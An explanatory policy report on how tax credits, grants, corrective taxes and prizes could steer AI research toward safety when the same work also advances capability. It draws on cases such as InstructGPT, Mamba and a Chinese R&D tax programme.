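# Policy instruments for steering AI research when the same knowledge advances safety and capability

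## Why classing research as "safety" or "capability" fails as a basis for policy

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems cause, while AI capability research aims to make those systems able to do more. Developers have a reason to fund capability research because they can sell the results. Their reasons to fund safety research are weaker, since much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. Governments and charitable funders have therefore looked for policies that would make safety advance faster than capability. The usual proposal is to classify research as one or the other and support safety work with grants or tax relief. This classification is a poor basis for policy because much research advances both at once.

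Safety here means a reduction in the expected harm that AI systems do to people other than their developer. Capability means what the systems can do for the people who use and pay for them. Both words describe effects, so one project can have both, whatever its researchers intended. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside the decision that produced it, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours. A spillover is an effect of research that extends beyond its aim or its owner, as when a rival copies a published method or a technique built for safety makes a model more useful.

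### How economists steer technology

The oldest tool for dealing with an externality is the corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. It charges a firm for the harm its activity does to others. If a tonne of smoke does 50 pounds of damage to the neighbours, the firm pays 50 pounds a tonne, so it keeps producing smoke only where the output is worth more than the tax. The government doesn't need to decide how the firm should clean up, but it does need to measure the smoke.

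Such a tax also changes which machines people invent, an effect economists call directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) sets out an influential model of it. In the model, an economy produces goods from a clean input and a dirty one. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses to work on clean or dirty technology, whichever is more profitable, and a success improves one machine in that sector by a fixed proportion. The dirty sector attracts research because it starts with better machines and a bigger market, and each discovery there builds on earlier ones. Without intervention, the economy reaches an environmental disaster.

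The remedy combines a carbon tax, to hold down current emissions, with a subsidy for clean research (or a tax on dirty profits), to draw scientists into clean technology. A carbon tax could do both jobs, but only at a rate so high that it would distort the economy more than necessary. How long the policy must last depends on how well the clean input can replace the dirty one. If they are close substitutes, the government can eventually withdraw, because clean technology becomes good enough to attract scientists without help. If they are weaker substitutes, the intervention has to be permanent. If they are complements, the only way to avoid disaster in the model is to stop long-run growth.

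There is decent evidence that inventors respond to prices in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work on air conditioners, which became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews the later studies and finds ample evidence that higher fuel and energy prices redirect innovation.

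It is tempting to read "safety" for clean and "capability" for dirty. But the model contains an assumption so natural in energy that a reader can miss it. Write *s* for the share of scientists in a sector, *η* for their chance of success and *γ* for the size of each improvement. Then, on average, the two technologies grow each period at these rates:

- clean technology: *γ* × *η*(clean) × *s*(clean)
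- dirty technology: *γ* × *η*(dirty) × *s*(dirty)

Research on clean technology does not advance dirty technology; improving solar cells, for example, does not improve coal boilers. A subsidy for clean research works because the scientists it draws from the dirty sector stop contributing to that sector. In AI, however, a researcher hired to work on safety may also advance capability. This report uses "entanglement" to mean that one piece of research advances both.

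Safety research is also an unusual substitute. A solar panel replaces a coal boiler, but developers apply a safety technique to a capable AI system, and the technique is of little use without one. The analogy probably doesn't extend much further, but it suggests that AI is closer to the model's harder cases than to the one where a temporary intervention is enough.

### Two cases of entanglement

In early 2022, OpenAI, which released ChatGPT later that year, had a language model called GPT-3 that was good at continuing text but poor at doing what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their operators intend.) The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate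 those examples. The contractors then ranked competing answers from the model, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to give answers that the second model predicted would rank highly.

The work succeeded as safety research, though unevenly. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, the new InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. They produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but did no better on tests of bias. The work succeeded even more clearly as a product improvement. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size,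 they preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time. The two training stages for the largest model used less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which led Ouyang and colleagues to conclude that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

That finding is relevant to safety research and also commercially useful. The same obedience also made the model less safe in some cases. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 models of the same size. Researchers still disagree about how much the technique sped up the field. Its defenders say that training models simply to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed the method soon anyway. Its critics give it much of the credit for ChatGPT's success and the investment that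 followed. A grants office could hardly have settled this question in advance, since people who know the work well still cannot agree on it years later.

The other case is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Many people count it as safety research almost by definition, since knowing how a model reaches its answers should help in spotting dangerous behaviour. Around 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms inside Transformers, the design behind most language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. The researchers proposed that these mechanisms explain much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

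*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used the finding for a different purpose, to help develop a rival to the Transformer that handles long texts with less computation by compressing what it has read into a summary of fixed size. Earlier designs of this kind updated the summary by the same rule whatever the input, so they could not keep or drop information selectively. Gu and Dao used the induction-head task as one of two test problems that exposed this weakness, and fixed it by making the update rule depend on the input. The resulting model generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size, and the 3-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice as large.

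It is debatable how much credit interpretability deserves for this. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a direct influence on Mamba's design. Gu and Dao are slightly more modest. They describe the induction heads task as a source of intuition, alongside a copying task, and also point to a connection with the gates in older recurrent networks. Someone might well have arrived at the same design without induction heads. The idea is still in use. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model of 550 billion parameters that mixes Mamba layers with the Transformer's attention layers, and NVIDIA kept the hybrid for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

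With InstructGPT, a single training run made the model both better behaved and more useful. OpenAI could see both results, and an inspector with full access to the company could have seen them too. With Mamba, the capability gain came later, from other people who had read a published paper. Inspecting the original interpretability project would not have revealed this gain because it had not happened yet.

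### Why better definitions do not settle it

One response is to define safety research more carefully. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) collects the arguments people use to do this and finds them unconvincing. Some people argue that alignment concerns how well a system can be aimed, which is separate from how powerful it is. Others argue that humans prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy human preferences makes it cleverer. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither gives an official much help with a particular grant application. The paper contrasts this with ordinary computing, where an engineer can usually tell a speed improvement from a security improvement.

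They propose looking for "differential" safety progress, meaning improvements that raise safety disproportionately relative to the system's other properties. This seems right, but it changes the question from which class a project belongs to into how much it improves safety and how much it improves everything else. Answering that requires measurement, but Ren and colleagues found that scores on many existing safety tests rise and fall with general capability.

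Researchers disagree about whether the overlap is a problem. Orgad and colleagues report that some in the field treat safety as the only proper aim of interpretability and regard performance gains as a "dual use" hazard. Orgad and colleagues themselves want interpretability to improve both safety and performance. A subsidy for interpretability would fund both groups.

A regulator is in a worse position than any of these researchers. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives two reasons why officials would struggle to enforce a rule reserving computing power for safety: companies know more than the regulator about what their projects are for, and "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities". Auditors with access to a company's records could reduce the information gap, and with it the temptation to relabel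 ordinary work as safety, but that access would not settle how to class a project that mixes the two.

Generous funding for mixed research may do harm if too much of the work advances capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models AI companies racing to deploy their systems. Under a range of conditions, they race even though their expected losses exceed their expected gains. An intermediary helps them share computing power and data, charges a corrective tax on each deal equal to the expected damage from the resulting speed-up, and spends the money on alignment research. If a fraction *ρ* of that research in effect advances capability, each pound adds to the pace of safety learning in proportion to 1 − *ρ* and to the pace of capability growth in proportion to *ρ*. When *ρ* is low enough, this range of conditions closes in finite time. Kapelko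 proves that above a critical value of *ρ*, enlarging the scheme does not make it work. The money can still speed up the race even if the tax is set correctly and the researchers are honest.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a compatible result from a different model, in which a regulator divides one company's computing power between capability research, safety research and paying customers. In the cases Gan tested, the regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, except where safety work also advances capability. Both results come from stylised models that do not measure how large this leakage is in practice, but they show that its size can determine whether a policy works at all.

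### What an instrument can act on

Sorting research by kind is only one way to influence it. AI Futures Project distinguishes a policy's *target*, the thing it acts on, from its *mechanism*, such as a tax, a minimum share or a flat requirement. Their long list of targets can be reduced to four here.

- The label of the research. A tax credit for safety research depends on someone deciding that the work belongs in that class.
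- An input, above all compute, the computing power that goes into building and running models. Officials can tax it, cap it or reserve part of it. As Gan notes, compute is far easier to detect and count than the purpose it serves.
- The spread of results. Rules can require a company to publish its findings, or to keep them back.
- The outcome. A prize, a damages claim or a permit to deploy depends on what a system does, or on evidence about what it would do.

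A rule that companies must spend a quarter of their compute on safety measures an input, but someone must still decide which research counts as safety, which is as hard here as under any other rule. AI Futures Project recognized this and proposed enforcing the rule by requiring companies to publish the work. A company would then gain little by counting capability research toward the quota, because competitors could read it.

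Policies that avoid these labels have drawbacks too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax can shape incentives without settling contested technical definitions of AI, but that a tax on a proxy may misprice harms that vary between settings. A tax on electricity, for example, would charge the same for a megawatt-hour used to look for dangerous behaviour in a model as for one used to make the model stronger. Inputs are easy to count partly because the count ignores what they are used for. People care about outcomes, but these are the hardest to observe, especially when the outcome is a catastrophe that has not occurred.

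### Three projects

To compare instruments on equal terms, suppose a developer can put a unit of compute into any of three projects. Project A builds a tool for inspecting models and yields 3 units of safety and 1 of capability. Project B improves the feedback used in training and yields 1 unit of safety and 3 of capability. Project C is a larger training run that yields no safety and 4 units of capability.

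Each unit of capability earns the developer 1 and causes 0.5 of expected harm to other people. Each unit of safety removes 1 of expected harm to other people and earns the developer nothing. The value to society is the developer's gain plus the effect on other people.

| Project | Safety | Capability | Developer's gain | Effect on others | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection tool | 3 | 1 | 1 | +2.5 | 3.5 |
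| B: better training feedback | 1 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| C: larger training run | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The developer ranks the projects C, B, A, and society ranks them in the reverse order. The numbers are made up, and later sections use them to test each policy instrument.

The figures in the example are assumed, but they are roughly in line with what people in the field suppose. In its projections, AI Futures Project assumes that safety research using 25 per cent of a company's compute would advance capability as much as spending another 5 per cent directly on capability, or a fifth as much per unit of compute. In the example, project A produces a quarter as much capability as project C.

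Society's ranking also holds under a fair amount of disagreement about the figures. If a unit of safety is worth 1, the ranking is the same for any positive harm from capability, and setting that harm at 0.5 affects only the size of the gaps. The ranking would reverse if a unit of safety removed less than 0.5 of harm, because capability would then be worth more to society even after subtracting the damage it does. Somebody who believes safety research removes so little harm has no reason to want any of these policies.

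Project B is safety research by any ordinary definition because it removes one unit of expected harm, and the InstructGPT team could have described their work the same way. But Project B's 3 units of capability add 1.5 units of harm, so people other than the developer end up worse off by 0.5. A yes-or-no label does not distinguish Project B from Project A, which has three parts safety to one part capability, the reverse of B's proportions.

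A project can also change category while it is under way. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) first trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model was making up facts. This is an inspection tool, nearly identical to project A. They then trained a second set of probes to grade the model's attempts to retract or correct its errors, and used those grades as a reward in further training, as in project B. With the detecting probes still prompting corrections, the model became 58 per cent less likely to state falsehoods, although only about 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors unprompted. The grading probes were also about 90 times cheaper per attempt graded than the checking system they imitated. A funder could have correctly certified the work as an inspection tool at the start, before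 it became a training method.

If someone could measure both safety and capability, the economists' solution would work here without any labels. A corrective tax of 0.5 per unit of capability leaves the developer with 0.5 from A, 1.5 from B and 2 from C. This does not change the developer's ranking of the projects, and neither would any other tax below 1. A subsidy of 1 per unit of safety, without the tax, makes each project worth 4 to the developer, who is then indifferent between them. With both the tax and the subsidy, the projects are worth 3.5, 2.5 and 2 to the developer, which matches their value to society. As in the model of clean and dirty energy, the tax and the subsidy serve different purposes, and the policy needs both.

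Nobody can directly measure how much a research project contributes to safety, and a company's description of its own project is a poor substitute. Policymakers should therefore judge each instrument by whether it still favours the project that contributes more to safety when nobody can certify which project that is.

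## The case for subsidising safety research, and the problem of relabelling

Governments already subsidise many kinds of research, so an obvious way to get more safety research is to subsidise that too. A grant pays for a chosen project, while a tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on qualifying work. Either is a category subsidy if the work qualifies by counting as safety research, regardless of what it achieves. The two best-developed American proposals are for tax credits.

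### Why a credit appeals

The fullest argument for a subsidy comes from two law professors, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They estimate that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe, and they attribute the gap to harm that developers don't have to pay for. Regulation could make developers bear that cost, but the US government now treats AI as a race with China and regulation as a handicap in it. A tax credit avoids that objection because it makes safety research more profitable without making capability research less so.

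*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) adds some practical arguments. With a credit, no senator has to defend a restriction on American companies. Regulators also don't yet know what to require, since AI has no established equivalent of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo fitted years before US law required any seat belt. A credit would fund the work of finding out, and courts could later treat the resulting practices as the standard of reasonable care. The money would also strengthen the position of people inside each company who already argue for safety, and Congress could raise or lower the rate as AI progressed. Arbel judges such a measure by whether the public is better off with it than without it, which is a fair test but a fairly easy one to pass.

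The model for the credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Companies had neglected these diseases because so few patients would buy the drugs. Hundreds of orphan drugs have won approval since. Arbel stresses that the companies were never short of money, and that the orphan drug credit worked by changing how they spent additional money. AI developers are also well funded, so the AI credit is meant to influence a research director's decision about which team gets the next cluster of chips.

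OpenAI is the standard example of that decision going against safety. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), published in Fortune, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips, although its total allocation was far below the promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

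This is good evidence for Arbel's diagnosis, because OpenAI had the compute and chose to use it elsewhere. It is also a warning about promises to spend a given amount on safety. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the compute in the final year.

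A tax credit would have to specify which research counts as safety research, a question OpenAI at least avoided by naming a team. When the team broke up, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach built around testing models under development and a "harmony of safety and capabilities". A company that works this way could probably report a large safety budget without giving a team like Superalignment any more chips.

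### How officials would decide what qualifies

The more concrete of the two proposals is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*. This advocacy group was pressing Republicans to include it in that year's budget package, Axios (2025) reported in March. The credit would cover 25 per cent of a developer's spending in eight areas:

- AI governance
- security against attacks and unauthorised access
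- AI safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration

To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on these areas than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme and decide which research belongs under the eight areas set by Congress. They could consult other agencies on definitions, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

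In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the group's thinking and describes the list as deliberately expansive. It would be hard to exclude much research under such a list. The alignment heading could cover the training method behind InstructGPT, and research on "effective human-AI interaction paradigms" could include much ordinary product design.

The size of the benefit is also unclear. Haykel imagines a developer with 1 billion dollars of pre-tax income and 40 million dollars of qualifying research. A true 25 per cent credit would cut the developer's tax bill by 10 million dollars. Haykel instead treats the 10 million as income exempt from tax, which at the US corporate rate of 21 per cent saves 2.1 million dollars, or about 5 per cent of the research cost. Developers without taxable profits would get nothing from either version, so Haykel suggests letting them take the credit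 as a refund or sell it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel first set out their scheme in a draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), which combined the research credit with tax penalties for unsafe developers and credits for people who buy safe systems. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says it would support spending on alignment research, tests of how well systems withstand attack, interpretability, and training staff in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede that AI safety lacks the clear regulatory endpoints of drug development. They propose starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them as the field matures, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability in the meantime.

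Arbel thinks the most serious objection to the idea is that safety spending is hard to tell from capability spending, and answers it partly with audits and attestation, in which someone formally vouches for a claim. A summary of the draft on Arbel's website lists three resources for checking claims: the IRS's experience with ordinary research credits, detailed safety documentation from each company, and the industry's emerging benchmarks.

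These checks should catch a company that claims the subsidy for work it never did, or that labels an ordinary training run "alignment". They are much less effective for mixed research. In the three-project example, the company could truthfully document that project B, the better training feedback, reduces expected harm. An auditor could confirm every line and the company would still get the subsidy. Benchmarks could help if they measured safety separately from capability, but Arbel acknowledges the finding that many don't.

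The orphan drug credit had an eligibility rule that was easier to enforce. In the United States a disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people, which officials can estimate without judging the merits of the research. Companies have still stretched this definition by seeking orphan status for narrow uses of drugs that sell widely. Humira, for years the world's best-selling medicine, has orphan status for a form of childhood arthritis, among other conditions. This one case doesn't show that the policy failed, and the children with arthritis presumably benefited, but it does show that a company can honestly qualify with a product that needed little help. AI safety has no equivalent of counting patients, so it would be easier to qualify for a safety subsidy in this way.

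### What the credit does to the choice of project

Suppose officials pay a subsidy *z* for any project with a plausible safety justification, which A and B have but C does not. The developer then gains 1 + *z* from A, 3 + *z* from B and 4 from C.

| Project | No subsidy | *z* = 0.5 | *z* = 2 | *z* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection tool | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| B: better training feedback | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 13 |
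| C: larger training run | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer stays with C if the subsidy is below 1 and switches to B if it is above 1. It never chooses A, however large the subsidy, because B earns the same subsidy and 2 more from capability.

The switch from C to B is still an improvement. Harm to other people falls from 2 to 0.5, and the value to society rises from 2 to 2.5. That rise is a third of the possible gain, since A would have been worth 3.5. The credit passes Arbel's test in this case, because the public is better off with it than without it, provided that raising the money doesn't cost too much.

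But it passes only if B replaces C. If the developer buys more compute and runs B in addition to its existing work, each extra unit of B leaves other people 0.5 worse off. If the developer was going to run B anyway, the subsidy buys no extra research and only makes the company richer, which may itself do harm. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled such support among competing developers and found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while subsidising a slightly more safety-conscious one can often reduce it.

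A 25 per cent rate may also be too low to make the developer switch from C. If the gains of 1, 3 and 4 are revenue before the developer pays for its compute, C is worth running only if a unit of compute costs less than 4. A credit for a quarter of that cost is then worth less than 1, which is too little to make up the difference between 3 and 4, so C remains the best choice.

The same arithmetic applies outside this made-up example. If a developer has limited compute, a 25 per cent credit can change its choice only in favour of a safety project that already earns more than three-quarters as much as the capability project it would replace. Safety projects that earn that much are likely to be the ones that add most to capability. To move compute from C to A, the credit would have to cover more than 75 per cent of A's cost, and officials would have to refuse it to B.

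Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose one measure that doesn't depend on the category. It would take back tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe and spend the money on public safety research. This ties the subsidy to an outcome, so it could in principle favour A over B. But a developer can lose no more than the credit it received. A is the better choice only if the extra chance of losing the credit under B, multiplied by *z*, exceeds B's commercial advantage of 2. With a subsidy of 4, B would have to be more than 50 percentage points likelier than A to trigger repayment. With a subsidy of 2 or less, no repayment rule could make A the better choice. The 2025 draft's separate tax surcharges could take more than the credit, but they are penalties, and the political case for a credit rests on avoiding penalties.

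### What Chinese firms did with a research tax cut

So far we have assumed that the developer is honest. Tax credits also encourage relabelling, which means reporting work a developer would have done anyway under a heading that qualifies for a subsidy. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measurement of relabelling. It studies InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cuts the corporate income tax rate to 15 per cent for firms that qualify as high-tech, mainly by spending a large enough share of their sales revenue on research and development (R&D). The standard rate was 33 per cent until 2008 and 25 per cent after that.

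The programme is useful to economists because it has a sharp threshold. Before 2008, every firm had to spend 5 per cent of sales on research to qualify. A reform then changed the threshold to 6 per cent for small firms, 4 per cent for medium ones and 3 per cent for large ones. A large firm that raised its research spending from 2.9 to 3 per cent of sales therefore went from getting no benefit to paying the lower tax rate on all its profits.

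Chen and colleagues had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. When they plotted research spending as a share of sales, firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms were an especially clear test. They had low tax rates before the reform and did not cluster, but began to cluster at 3 per cent once they lost those rates. By 2011, the programme had raised reported research by about 25 per cent among the large firms within reach of the threshold.

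Some of that increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. If a firm renames some of its travel budget as research, its other administrative expenses should appear to fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found such a fall at each threshold. For large firms it was 0.8 per cent of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported on VoxEU that financial controllers at large Chinese firms confirmed that relabelling administrative expenses was the most likely method. Inventing expenses was harder because the tax authority could compare invoices from both sides of a sale.

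The drop alone doesn't prove relabelling, since a firm might have moved money from administration to research, or started counting research it had overlooked. It also doesn't show how much was relabelled in total, so Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm weighs the cost of real research against the risk of being caught misreporting, and fitted it to the records. They estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported research was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3 per cent for a firm near the honest end to 42.3 per cent for one near the other end. Assuming that a quarter of the drop in administrative costs was genuine made little difference to the other estimates.

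The programme also produced real research. The median participating firm increased its true research spending by 16.4 per cent. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most, because real research would have cost them more. More generous tax cuts attracted more of these firms. In a simulation with the threshold at 6 per cent, cutting the favoured tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. Raising a subsidy to overcome companies' reluctance can therefore make relabelling worse.

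Chen and colleagues then compared the threshold with an American-style credit for each extra unit of research. They measured tax revenue lost relative to real research gained, so a lower score is better. If firms report honestly, the credit is far better, scoring about 0.15 against the threshold programme's 2.5. But when they assumed that firms would relabel as much under the credit as they did under InnoCom, the credit's score rose to 4.13. The two policies score the same when firms relabel 13.85 per cent of the research they report.

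When relabelling is common, the threshold works better than a general credit, partly because officials can focus their audits. Firms have to apply for InnoCom and undergo a special audit, which limits the number officials must check. Any firm can claim a general credit, so auditors have more firms to cover and misreporting is less risky. The credit also goes to firms that are already doing about as much research as they want. These firms add little real work in response, so most of what the government pays for is relabelled spending.

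How far this applies to rich countries is uncertain. Chen and colleagues expect relabelling to be worse in developing economies, where tax enforcement is weaker. They also cite American research on the problem from the 1980s and a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office as signs that it worries policymakers elsewhere, but these citations don't give an American figure equivalent to the 24.2 per cent.

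The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to contain a threshold of its own. To qualify, a developer must spend more than it did the previous year, and Haykel's example applies the 25 per cent rate to the full 40 million dollars rather than only to the increase. If the developer had spent 39 million the year before, the last million would earn it the whole 10 million dollar credit. A company about to fall just short would have a strong reason to look for another million dollars of existing work that fits one of the eight headings. That work would then raise its baseline for the following year, when it would have to find still more. Applying the credit only to the increase would remove this sudden jump in the benefit, although relabelled work would still count towards the increase.

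### Would AI developers bother to cheat?

Arbel thinks the danger of abuse is small, because developers' incentives to invest in capability are "already saturated". Developers already fund the capability projects they consider worthwhile. Diverting a modest safety subsidy into more capability research would be irrational, because it would gain them little and could embarrass them badly.

This argument is quite persuasive about deliberate fraud. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so auditors could examine each one closely, and close auditing is what made InnoCom harder to abuse. Many employees would know about a fictitious safety programme, and Kahn's article shows that employees sometimes talk to journalists even when they fear losing their jobs or shares. No sensible company would risk exposure for a credit worth a small fraction of its budget.

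But a company doesn't have to want more capability research to profit from relabelling. The Chinese firms that reported travel as research did it for the tax cut, and AI developers could relabel capability work to get the credit. A huge capability budget makes this worse because it contains more to relabel. If a developer spends 100 times as much on capability as on safety, which is within the range Eyal-Cohen and Arbel give, it can double its reported safety research by reclassifying 1 per cent of its capability spending. This might not even require a false statement, because plenty of mixed work would fit the definitions.

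Arbel's reply is weakest when developers follow the rules. A developer can choose B over A because it earns more, describe it accurately and pass the audit, leaving no scheme for a journalist to expose. If a unit of capability earns the developer *v*, B earns 2*v* more than A, so saturation would close the gap only if more capability had no commercial value at all. It still seems to have some. OpenAI turned down its Superalignment team's requests for chips, which suggests it had other uses for them that it valued more. This supports the case for intervening, but it counts against the idea that developers are indifferent to where the next unit of compute goes.

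The bias towards B arises because whoever chooses the project also sells the capability. Grants can partly avoid this. A university group with no model to sell earns little from the extra capability in B, so it has less reason to prefer B to A. A funder can also pick individual projects, whereas a tax credit pays for every claim that qualifies. But the funder still has to judge which project does more for safety, and a published result can still help someone build a stronger model, as the work on induction heads did. Grants to outsiders also have a drawback for supporters of the credit such as Haykel, who wants the leading developers to do this research because they have the money, the expertise and the closest access to the newest systems. At present, a subsidy can rarely go to people who have both the best access and the least reason to favour capability.

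## The case for prizes and purchase commitments

Grants and tax credits pay for research before anyone knows what it will achieve, so officials have to judge a project by its description. Economists call this push funding. With pull funding, the funder pays only for a result that somebody has already shown. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* argues for using more pull funding in AI safety. Its main attraction is that the funder doesn't need to know in advance what kind of research will produce the winning idea. A team working on faster chips would get the money if it found the best way to catch a deceptive model, while a project labeled as safety research would get nothing unless it worked.

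### Who decides, and who takes the risk

The funder writes a specification of the result it will pay for and names a sum and a judge. Researchers who decide to try fund their own work. When a team submits a result, the judge tests it against the specification, and the funder pays only if it passes. The researchers therefore bear the risk of failure, which the funder would bear under a grant.

The simplest kind of prize pays the first entrant to reach a set target. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski (2025) promises a million dollars for the first open-source AI to score above 90 per cent on a programming test. The first round drew 616 teams. The organisers started collecting the test questions only after entries closed, so nobody could train a system on the answers.

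A judged retrospective prize needs no detailed specification, because a jury rewards whatever turned out to matter. One comment under Delaney's essay sketches a billion-dollar version. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, the first meeting one year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would award 10 million dollars to whoever had done most to make the year it was judging go well. But researchers would have to guess what a jury will value a decade from now.

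An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a specification, or to top up its price. *Innovation inducement prizes*, Williams's review of the academic literature, gives the example of a medicine for which a poor country pays 1 dollar a treatment and sponsors add 15. The manufacturer earns nothing until countries order the medicine, and it accepts a cap on the long-run price in return for the top-up.

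Governments can also influence AI companies through their customers. Arbel proposes a tax credit for people and businesses that buy certified AI services, perhaps 10 per cent of what they pay. Developers who lead on safety would also get priority in federal purchasing and faster security clearances. Unlike a research credit, a buyer's credit would reach foreign developers who sell in the United States. Arbel compares it to American tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led Korean manufacturers to redesign their appliances.

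| Instrument | Who sets the target | Who judges | When money moves | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-past-the-post prize | Funder, in advance | A test, or judges applying one | At the first pass | Entrants |
| Judged retrospective prize | Jury, afterwards | Jury | Years later, perhaps | Entrants |
| Advance market commitment | Funder, in advance | Assessors, then buyers | With each unit sold | Suppliers |
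| Buyer's credit or government preference | Certifier | Certifier, then buyers | With each sale | Developers |

### Paying for safety by the unit

In the three-project example, suppose a funder pays *p* for each unit of safety a project really produces. The developer then gains 1 + 3*p* from A, 3 + *p* from B and 4 from C.

| Project | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection tool | 2.5 | 4 | 7 |
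| B: better training feedback | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| C: larger training run | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Once *p* exceeds 1, A is the best choice. The funder pays three times as much for A as for B, which it would not do under a category subsidy, and nobody has to classify either project. At *p* = 2, every project is worth twice as much to the developer as to society, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute would also rank any other project correctly.

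Most real prizes pay for reaching a threshold, not by the unit, and a prize with a low threshold works like a category subsidy. If 1 unit of safety is enough to win, A and B both qualify, and the developer picks B for its extra sales. If winning takes 3 units, only A qualifies, and any prize above 3 makes A the best choice for a developer who is sure to win. A developer with a one-in-four chance of winning would need a prize above 12. The funder therefore has to know roughly how much safety is achievable and be able to measure it. If the safety score rises with capability, the prize may reward B or C instead.

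### When a prize beats a grant

The economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts in 1983. In Williams's summary, prizes and contracts are better than patents if the government knows as much as researchers about the costs and benefits of each project, because a patent lets its owner charge monopoly prices. If researchers know more, and the government has to fix its terms before it can learn what they know, patents may be better, because companies will use their private knowledge to drop projects that customers wouldn't value.

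That advantage of patents mostly disappears for AI safety. A patent on an inspection tool earns whatever developers will pay, and most of the people the tool protects aren't customers. The funder therefore has to estimate the result's value itself, and can easily get it wrong.

The choice between a prize and a grant depends largely on who can tell which team will succeed. If the funder can tell, it may as well pay that team in advance. If only the researchers have a good idea of their chances, a prize lets them act on that knowledge. Delaney adds that the solution to a prize problem should be easy to verify. A mathematical proof can take years to find and much less time to check, but in policy research, recognising a good idea may be harder than coming up with it.

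### What past prizes bought

In 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. No vehicle got further than about 7 miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Members of the leading teams later ran Google's self-driving car project.

The Ansari XPRIZE offered 10 million dollars to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A team won it in 2004, after 26 teams had reportedly spent more than 100 million dollars in total. The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered 20 million dollars to the first private team to land a rover on the Moon. It expired in 2018 without a winner, so Google kept the prize money and the entrants bore their own costs.

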